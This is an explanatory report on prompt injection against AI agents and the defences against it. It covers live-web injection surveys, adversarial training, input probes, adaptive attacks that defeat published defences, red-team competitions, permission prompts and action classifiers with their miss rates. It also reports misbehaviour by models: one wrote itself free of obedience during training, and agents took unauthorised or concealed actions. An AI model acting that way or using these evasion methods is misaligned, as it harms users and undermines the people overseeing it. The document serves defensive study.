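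Similar problems can arise without an attacker, though they are not prompt injection. OpenAI found that a model in training, while summarising its own work to save space, had added a paragraph to the summary declaring itself free of its role and of obedience to companies. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour afterwards. Ye and colleagues point to cases where Claude wrote text that sounded like a user's command and later treated it as a real one. An agent that mistakes its own words for the user's approval could take a serious action that nobody authorised.

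Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would extend the definition of prompt injection to include false claims, not only instructions. This suits designers, who have to deal with both. But the broader definition also covers much ordinary fraud, and it makes attacks harder to count because a false claim looks like any other sentence.

### Injection on the live web

To count injections on public websites, researchers search for instructions aimed at AI systems. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. Google searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to check whether each match was out of place on its page, and had people review the results. Most of the raw matches were harmless, such as security articles about prompt injection.

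The remaining cases included many pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and efforts to keep AI systems off a site. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. Some site owners asked for AI summaries to include useful context, which Google considers benign. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several sites with commands meant to delete the files on a user's machine. It judged both kinds of attack unsophisticated and thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not give the underlying number of cases. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint published further real-world evidence in the same week.

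Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases and validated the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts. Site operators had put in about 81% of the injections themselves, and less than 2% came from users' comments and posts. Most of the rest were in material that other people had placed on a site, such as job advertisements.

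Further cases from two search engines for internet-connected machines raised the total to 15,387. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on summarising such pages. Compliance with the injected instructions reached 8% for smaller models given plain text, but was about 1% or less when the input preserved the page's structure.

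Both searches relied on known phrases, so they would miss the setup instructions in Willison's example and the false approvals in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and has no access to private email. Someone who wanted Larkfield's customer list would email the support address, and no web crawler would find that message.

An attack on Cline, a coding agent, shows what these surveys can miss. Cline's developers used Claude Code to sort fault reports, which anyone could submit. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in a report's title could lead, through several steps, to the theft of the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Willison writes that the developers were slow to act on Khan's warning, and that an anonymous attacker then published an unauthorised version. That version only installed OpenClaw, but the attacker could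 have done far more damage.

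## How well current models resist injected instructions

Khan's route into Cline depended on a model obeying the title of a bug report. Developers try to prevent this by training models to ignore instructions in tool results, and some products also screen those results before the model acts on them. Both defences have improved quickly. In tests published in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted more than 99% of individual injection attempts in coding and computer use. But its failures were concentrated in a few scenarios, and in some of those an attacker needed only a few attempts to succeed.

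### Training the model

To train a model to resist injection, developers give it simulated jobs, such as sorting email, with a hostile instruction planted in one of the tool results. They reward the model for both ignoring the instruction and finishing the job, because a model rewarded only for avoiding attacks could learn to abandon any job that looked risky.

*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such scheme. At each step the model gains 2 points for recognising and refusing an attack, and loses 8 if the attack succeeds. It also gains 1.2 points for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting a step. The 8-point penalty makes the model cautious, and the separate task score keeps it from earning full marks by abandoning the task.

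How well this training works depends heavily on which attacks the developer includes. Most training sets contain blunt commands that have nothing to do with the user's task and demand an immediate tool call. A model can learn to spot those features without learning whom it should obey. To test this, Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for tool-using agents, so that the malicious step looked like part of the job and came later. They kept the attacker's goal, the position of the injected text and the targeted tool the same. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 6% to 21%.

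One training method tries to keep its attacks effective as the defending model improves. A second model searches for attacks that still work, favouring those that the defending model is slowest to react to. The defending model trains on these, and the cycle repeats. Across three benchmarks, the attack success rate fell from 36% to 4%, and the model completed 83% of its tasks while under attack, compared with 60% for the best rival defence. The designers ran these tests on their own defence, so the results show that varied training helps, but not how well the model would resist a determined outside attacker.

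### Screening what the model reads

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which reports the company's pre-release tests of the model, describes the "prompt injection probes" used in many Anthropic products. When a tool returns an email or a web page, a probe checks it before the model acts and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. Unlike Ye and colleagues' role probe, which was a research instrument, these probes run while customers use the product. Some products also use a classifier to check the agent's proposed actions.

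Screening can catch an attack that the model would have obeyed, but a screen also has to recognise the attack from its text, so it can fail for the same reasons as training. In the experiment with the 48 rewritten attacks, the success rate against PIGuard, a program that filters an agent's inputs, rose from 15% to 33%. Against another guard program, TSGuard, it rose from 8% to 54%, nearly as high as with no defence.

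### Why fixed test sets mislead

Until recently, researchers usually tested a defence on a published collection of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed that passing such a test is weak evidence that a defence works. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. Attack success rates had been reported as near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

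The attacks were adaptive, meaning each attempt drew on the results of earlier ones. In one method, a language model proposed changes to a set of attack texts, and a program kept the most successful texts for the next round. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model on its own successes. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Two of the defences rely on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content to keep the model on that task. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences, and human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. One successful text presented the malicious task as a step that had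 to come before the user's task. Repeating the user's request didn't prevent this attack, because the attack didn't depend on the model abandoning that request.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large amount of computing power to test whether a defence could be broken at all, so their results do not predict how often a criminal with a small budget would succeed. They do show that a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence of safety, since an attacker can study a defence first. The researchers came mostly from universities and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose own products face the same problem. Anthropic cites the paper in the Opus 5 system card as a reason for using attackers that learn.

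### The public competition

Paying many people to attack current models avoids some of the problems of a fixed set of attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with a $40,000 prize pool, run by the AI security company Gray Swan. The UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI developers sponsored it, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's authors. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

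Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary job and let the participant write one piece of the content it would read, such as a comment in a code repository or a field in a tool's output. The participant could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action, which a program checked, and its final reply gave the user no sign of it, which a language model checked.

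Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still found a successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

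These rates are hard to apply to real deployments. Real attackers seldom see an agent's conversation or know the names of its tools, so the researchers describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates are also lower because the competition counted an attack as a success only if it stayed hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate, and Opus 4.5 did so at about four times its official rate. If Larkfield's agent emailed the customer list to a stranger and then mentioned it in its report, the competition would not have counted a success, even though the stranger would have the list.

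The rates also depend on who is attacking, so a success rate means little without a description of the attacks behind it. Participants varied in skill, and a few of them produced a large share of the successes. To compare the models on equal terms, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on every model. Of these, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5, five times its rate in the competition, because the weak attempts were gone. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt against the same model succeeded 4.7% of the time.

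The reruns also showed that attacks that succeed against strong models are the most likely to work on other models. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios, across nine models, so an attacker who finds such a text does not need to know which model a company uses.

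Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, reports further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes, in which participants attack agents together with the software around them in real products. This setup will be closer to what a customer runs than a test of the model alone.

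### Anthropic's tests of Opus 5

The Opus 5 system card covers four kinds of test. Anthropic ran them on its own model and has a commercial interest in the results, although it used outside attacks and tools for several of them and published some unflattering comparisons.

The first test used a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. It contains 28 scenarios in which an injection tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. The builders took 1,130 attacks from a competition, choosing ones that worked on many models. A single attempt had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of at least one success. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Muse Spark did best among the models from other companies,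 at 16.5% within 15 attempts.

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through public services that may include safeguards, so this difference does not favour Anthropic. But nobody developed the attacks against Opus 5. Anthropic sets aside the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro because participants developed attacks directly against that model. The benchmark therefore measures how well Opus 5 resists recent, strong attacks developed on other models, and it is still a fixed set of attacks of the kind Nasr and colleagues warn about.

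For the coding test, Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through automated search, training and advice from human experts. Shade had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. When Opus 5 used extended thinking, meaning it reasoned at length before acting, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 13 scenarios. With probes switched on, the success rate fell to 0.18%, and attacks succeeded in four scenarios.

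The previous model, Opus 4.8, did much worse, with 7.03% of attempts succeeding, across 23 scenarios. Some of the difference may come from the test's design, because Shade had already been adapted to these 40 scenarios using earlier models that Anthropic does not name. If Opus 4.8 was among them, Shade was adapted to it and not to Opus 5. The results show that Opus 5 strongly resists an attacker adapted to the scenarios but not to the model.

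The computer-use test, in which the agent works through a screen, mouse and keyboard, was more demanding because Shade trained directly on the 14 test cases. It again had 200 attempts at each. Its attacks succeeded 0.54% of the time against Opus 5 with extended thinking, compared with 7.14% against Opus 4.8. Probes lowered the Opus 5 rate to 0.25%. Without extended thinking, the rate was 0.39% without probes and 0.43% with them, a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic rightly treats as noise.

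For web browsing, Anthropic used professional testers' attacks in 129 environments that it had kept out of training, with ten attempts at each. Opus 5 was weaker here than in coding, with 3.70% of attempts succeeding across 11 environments. With both the probes and the classifier that judges actions, no attempts succeeded. Claude Mythos 5 had been slightly more resistant than Opus 5 in coding, with a rate of 0.45%, but in browsing it followed the injected instructions in 29.7% of attempts. A company that chose Mythos 5 for its coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of letting it browse the web without safeguards.

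None of these tests let people spend weeks attacking Opus 5 live and adjusting their attacks to its replies. Anthropic included such a contest in earlier system cards, but was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published these results.

Later Anthropic models have kept most of these gains. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. In October, the company released Haiku 5.5, a cheaper and faster model. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when the agent worked through a graphical interface.

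### From one attempt to many

The earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, assumes that each of *k* attempts has the same independent chance *p* of success. In the coding test, *p* was 0.56% and *k* was 200, so the formula gives a success rate of 1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰, or about 67%. That would be about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade succeeded in only 13. The formula also overestimates the success rates in the other tests.

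| Opus 5 with extended thinking, no added safeguards | Attempts per scenario | Share of attempts that succeeded | Scenarios expected to fall if attempts were independent | Scenarios that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

The calculation fails because *p* differs between scenarios. In computer use, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The attacker's success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the 0.54% average doesn't match the rate in any of them. The variation is greater in browsing, where about 48 attempts succeeded in 11 environments with ten attempts each, a success rate of more than 40% in those environments.

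For a given average *p*, the more unevenly the rates are spread across scenarios, the fewer scenarios attackers break into over many attempts. Raising *p* in a weak scenario adds little to the chance of a break-in, because the attacker would probably have succeeded anyway, while lowering it in a strong scenario reduces that chance much more. Attempts within a scenario may also resemble one another, in which case a second failure gives less information than the first.

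In older results from a benchmark that The Decoder describes, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, those rates would have been 38% and 99%. In some scenarios an attack succeeded early, while in many of the others every attempt failed.

Probes seem to have reduced the number of weak scenarios more than they strengthened the ones that remained. In the coding test, they cut the number of successful attacks from about 45 to about 14, but in the scenarios where attacks still succeeded, the success rate was about 1.7% both with and without probes. This reading is tentative because the numbers are small and, for Mythos 5, the number of scenarios where attacks succeeded rose from eight to 11 with probes on. If it is correct, an operator whose agent is in one of the remaining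 weak scenarios gets little benefit from the average improvement.

Larkfield's agent, with its particular tools, instructions and incoming mail, is a single scenario, so a published rate of 0.56% does not mean that one malicious email in 179 will succeed against it. The agent may resist thousands of malicious emails or fail after a few. If its true rate were 7.5%, like that of the weak computer-use scenario, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

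Anthropic argues that its tests favor the attacker, because outsiders do not know how a company has set up its agent and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both obstacles would help protect Larkfield against someone who targeted it alone, provided that staff looked at suspicious mail. They matter less when an attacker puts one text on a public page and waits for agents to read it, a danger that Anthropic also describes. Clustering does not reduce the expected number of victims in that case, because that number depends only on the average success rate. If 10,000 agents read the page and the average success rate is 0.2%, about 20 will follow the instructions, even though the attacker made only one attempt on each.

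### One agent and 6,000 emails

The email challenge mentioned earlier, in which about 6,000 attempts failed, tested a single deployment in depth. Willison reports that the organiser, Fernando Irarrázaval, ran the agent on Claude Opus 4.6 and spent $500 on the model. Google suspended the agent's account because it was receiving so much mail.

If the attempts were independent and equally good, 6,000 failures would rule out a success rate above about 0.05% with 95% confidence. They were probably neither, since many participants must have tried similar ideas, and an experienced attacker with a valuable target might have worked longer than a visitor to a public game. The result is still good evidence that casual attacks on a well-instructed agent now usually fail, because this was a live agent that anyone could write to.

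The agent's instructions made its job easier by telling it never to reveal credentials, run commands, change its own files or send data to outside addresses because of anything in an email. Larkfield could copy the rule about credentials but not the one about commands, because its agent has to run code to investigate the faults that customers report by email.

The same model, Opus 4.6, did far worse in some of Anthropic's own tests, according to VentureBeat. When it worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Either the email challenge or this coding result alone would have made Opus 4.6 look almost immune.

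An operator can therefore learn more from attacking its own agent than from comparing published averages. Gray Swan has released the software behind its competition so that others can run their own, but it has not released most of the successful attacks. Larkfield could test its agent with the tools and instructions it uses and the kinds of email it handles, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model. Even if 200 attacks in a row failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and that limit would apply only to attacks like the ones tried.

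## Approval of actions by people and by classifiers

Another defence is to check an agent's actions before they run, whereas training and screening deal with the text it reads. After the model requests a tool call, the surrounding software can hold it until a person or a second model allows or blocks it. Either judge can compare the action with what the user asked for, which a firewall or kernel cannot do. The judge also doesn't have to recognise the attack, because whatever wording led Larkfield's agent to send out the customer list, the agent still has to request an email with that file attached.

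### Permission prompts

A person can approve or reject an agent's actions through a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's Manual mode shows the developer a prompt before most actions that edit files, use the network or run shell commands. The developer can also save a rule that lets similar commands run without a prompt.

Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve them too. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a job, so they don't approve everything they are shown, though some of those rejections must reflect a preference for a different design rather than a concern about safety.

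Many users also turn off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which can run any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off altogether.

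OpenAI has seen the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python". After enough interruptions, people stop reading the prompts or turn them off, which is known as approval fatigue. A system that asks for approval of every action can therefore end up with less supervision than one that asks rarely.

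### How an action classifier works

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the person with a classifier, a second model that reviews proposed actions. It became the default for new sessions on most subscription plans in August 2026. Anthropic's documentation sets out the order in which the software handles an action:

1. It applies any rules the user or administrator has set. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as the one for every Python command.
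2. It allows most actions that only read, and most edits to files in the working directory.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages of review. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material, reasoning before it decides. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

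The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The first stage missed 6.6% of them and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts at exfiltration, the full process missed 5.7%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

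The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for its own action. The software also removes tool results, so hostile text in an email or web page cannot reach the classifier directly. In one of Anthropic's examples, a file contains an instruction to send the project's credentials to a web address. The classifier never receives that file, but it can detect that the user didn't ask for the credentials to be sent there.

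The classifier often cannot tell where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that job in a list or invented it. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) treats this as a general problem for such systems. A classifier needs context to decide well, but more context gives an attacker more room to inject text and makes each check slower and more expensive.

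When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. An unattended agent like Larkfield's may have nobody to ask. In that case, according to Anthropic's documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, which checks fewer actions. Commands run freely inside a sandbox, and a second model reviews only requests to go beyond it. In an illustrative sample from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer, which denied seven.

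The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped its task. It also denied 99.3% of injected attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues also counted injected attempts to delete or tamper with data, though they considered most of the additional misses minor.

### The study with 1,053 testers

To compare how well people and classifiers judge actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

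The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published totals also show how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If a person as attentive as the testers had reviewed the commands the classifier allowed, the misses would have fallen from 116 to 110.

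Testers also grew less careful as they went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed the same throughout.

Since both judges faced the same commands, the study is good evidence that people working through a long series of prompts can miss even obvious dangers. It is weaker evidence of how often they would miss them in their own work. The testers had no code or customers of their own at risk, so they had less reason to be careful, though knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. An engineer changing a live customer database might refuse far more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

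The fall from 17% to 5% depends less on these conditions, because the stakes were equally low at the start and end of a session. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance by working faster.

The study also used only clearly dangerous commands. An attacker would prefer a dangerous command that looks routine, and the results don't show how well either judge would recognise one.

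Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis, and had a model grade the harm in each. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Unlike the paid testers, these users had their own projects at stake. But they also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

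### Tests against deliberate attacks

Most dangerous actions in ordinary use come from an agent's mistakes, so a judge that catches mistakes well may still fail against an attacker. Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to run the prompt injection test mentioned earlier. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times for each model. The attacks would have leaked private data, enabled fraud or caused other irreversible harm. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

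Trajectory Labs also tested the models with their approval systems switched off, and those results change the picture:

| | No approval system | With approval system |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude models** | 0.09% (average) | 0% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 19.03% | 5.83% |

An average of 0.09% over three models is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so its perfect score reflects the Claude models' own resistance to the attacks far more than the classifier's effectiveness. The Codex results are more informative. Successful attacks fell from 137 to 42 out of 720 with Auto-review on, although that mode also adds a sandbox, which may account for some of the drop.

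The comparison between the two companies has further limits. Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the tested models faced attacks designed for it. It also connected both products to a browser through its own software, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

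Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly. In a two-week pilot, it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode would block them. It gave Anthropic successful attacks and recommendations, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had not shared. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

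Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on the hidden set suggests that Anthropic had done more than patch the examples it was shown. But the 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the miss rate in real use. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger's August 2026 attack on Claude Code got code to run despite the classifier in three or four runs per sample, with only five runs in each.

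### Ambiguous requests

A classifier that compares actions with the user's request will have trouble when the request is vague. For *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer cluster. Each request left something open, for example by giving a range of job numbers that included other people's jobs. A fixed rule determined which items the agent could change. They then ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode and examined each of the 253 actions that would change something.

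Of these actions, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 (81%) of them. In 51 cases, the classifier did not check the action. The agent often couldn't find the usual command for a job, so it edited the file that recorded the jobs instead, and auto mode doesn't send such edits to the classifier. Anthropic exempts them because developers can review and undo changes to source code, but that reasoning is weaker when a file controls a running system.

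The classifier allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

These figures are compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets close together, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Ji and colleagues also tested a version from spring 2026, and Anthropic has since written more specific rules. One of them now blocks commands on a shared cluster that affect anything beyond the resource the user named.

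The benchmark contains no prompt injections, but it is relevant to them because vague instructions make more of an attacker's actions look authorized. Larkfield's agent has standing instructions to resolve customers' problems. A classifier would probably flag emailing the whole customer list to a stranger as outside those instructions. A reply that quotes another customer's correspondence would be harder to classify, since the agent's job is to send replies about past faults.

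### Commands that look legitimate

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study. His main objection is that it could miss the malicious package described earlier, whose setup steps look ordinary. The classifier has only the user's request to run the tests and the agent's proposal to prepare for them, so it is no better placed than a person to recognise the theft. Willison also wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's claims.

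According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier's default rules block some ways of downloading and running outside code. But they allow the agent to install packages that the project's files already list as dependencies, because developers do this constantly. If an attacker has taken over one of those packages, installing it looks like any other installation.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested approval with 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites files. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, but a tool that did only what the user asked. A judge that reads only the request and the command cannot tell the two apart.

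With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues ran Anthropic's software with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so this figure doesn't measure Anthropic's own classifier, but it does show the weakness of having a classifier approve actions. Their own stricter judge stopped more of the harmful commands but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless counterparts.

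Wu and colleagues then built Caper, a system that gives the judge more information. Caper first runs each command in a container without network access and records which files it changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. The judge receives a short report of these effects and decides whether they fit the user's request. If the judge blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. Harm fell to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with the same check and left the models unchanged, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

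Caper might catch Willison's package if the package tried to send data as soon as it ran, because the report would include the files the package had read and the connection it attempted. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code could detect the test environment or wait until later to act. Neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who tries this. Caper also checks only shell commands and cannot undo anything that reaches an outside service, so it would be of little use for the emails that Larkfield's agent sends.

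The developers of these systems acknowledge their limits. Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could sometimes mislead Auto-review, and write that nobody should treat it as "a guarantee of security". Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably worse than manual review for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

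Larkfield could follow that advice by requiring staff approval only for code changes and emails with attachments. Fewer prompts would reduce fatigue, but even fresh testers in Anthropic's study refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. Larkfield's prompts would probably work better if they showed the email's recipient and the attachment's contents, which staff can judge more easily than a command. Staff could still approve a code change that adds a malicious package. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agrees with Rehberger that an agent likely to attract attackers is safe only in a sandbox, with restricted network access and no valuable credentials within reach.

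## Rules enforced outside the model

People and classifiers sometimes fail to recognise a dangerous action. Ordinary code can apply a fixed rule instead. Designers who take this approach assume that an attacker may already control what the model requests, so they write a program that decides which requests take effect. Even if a hostile email completely fooled Larkfield's agent, the program could still stop the customer list from getting out. David C advises designers to put more effort into such safeguards than into keeping malicious text away from the model.

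### Monitors, labels and capabilities

A reference monitor is a program that checks every request against a policy before the request takes effect. J. P. Anderson described the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, with three requirements: every request goes through the monitor, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that recent defences for agents follow this design. The monitor usually sits between the model and its tools, where each request has a definite form, consisting of a tool name and the details of the call.

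The kernel checks which account made a request, but a monitor for an agent must check where the data behind the request came from. An integrity label records how far the system can trust a piece of data, usually based on who could have written it. In 1977 K. J. Biba proposed two rules for such labels. A program that reads low-integrity data drops to that level, and a program at a low level may not change anything at a higher one. For an agent, this means that low-integrity data may not determine a high-integrity action. Larkfield's agent may summarise a stranger's email, but it may not use the email to decide where a file goes.

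David C relays a simpler version from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger cannot read Larkfield's repository, so the agent could not read it either while handling a stranger's email. Taken literally, this rule would mean Larkfield's support agent could not do its job, which is to search the repository in response to what strangers write. Most of the designs that follow try to keep the agent more useful by separating the part that reads from the part that decides.

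Several of these systems also use capabilities. Capabilities like Hardy's would limit an agent's authority to the items its task requires. In the CaMeL system, however, a capability is a tag on a value that records where the value came from and who may read it.

### Separating reading from deciding

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted input, once read, cannot trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

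The strictest design is the action selector, in which the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A customer-service bot of this type might only be able to send a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. Context minimisation deals with hostile users. If a customer asks for a quote on a car, the model turns the request into a database query, and the software then deletes the customer's words from the model's context. The model writes the quote from the query's results, with any attempt to talk it into a discount already removed.

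In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. Malicious instructions in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but they can still change the body of the email.

The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no dangerous tools and may return only a simple answer. If the task is to collect this month's invoices, each model answers yes or no for one file. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the other files are handled.

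Map-reduce is a special case of the two-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. It works as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans the work. It can call tools but never sees untrusted text.
2. When the plan depends on an email, the software passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. The software stores the quarantined model's answer, such as an address, as a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name.
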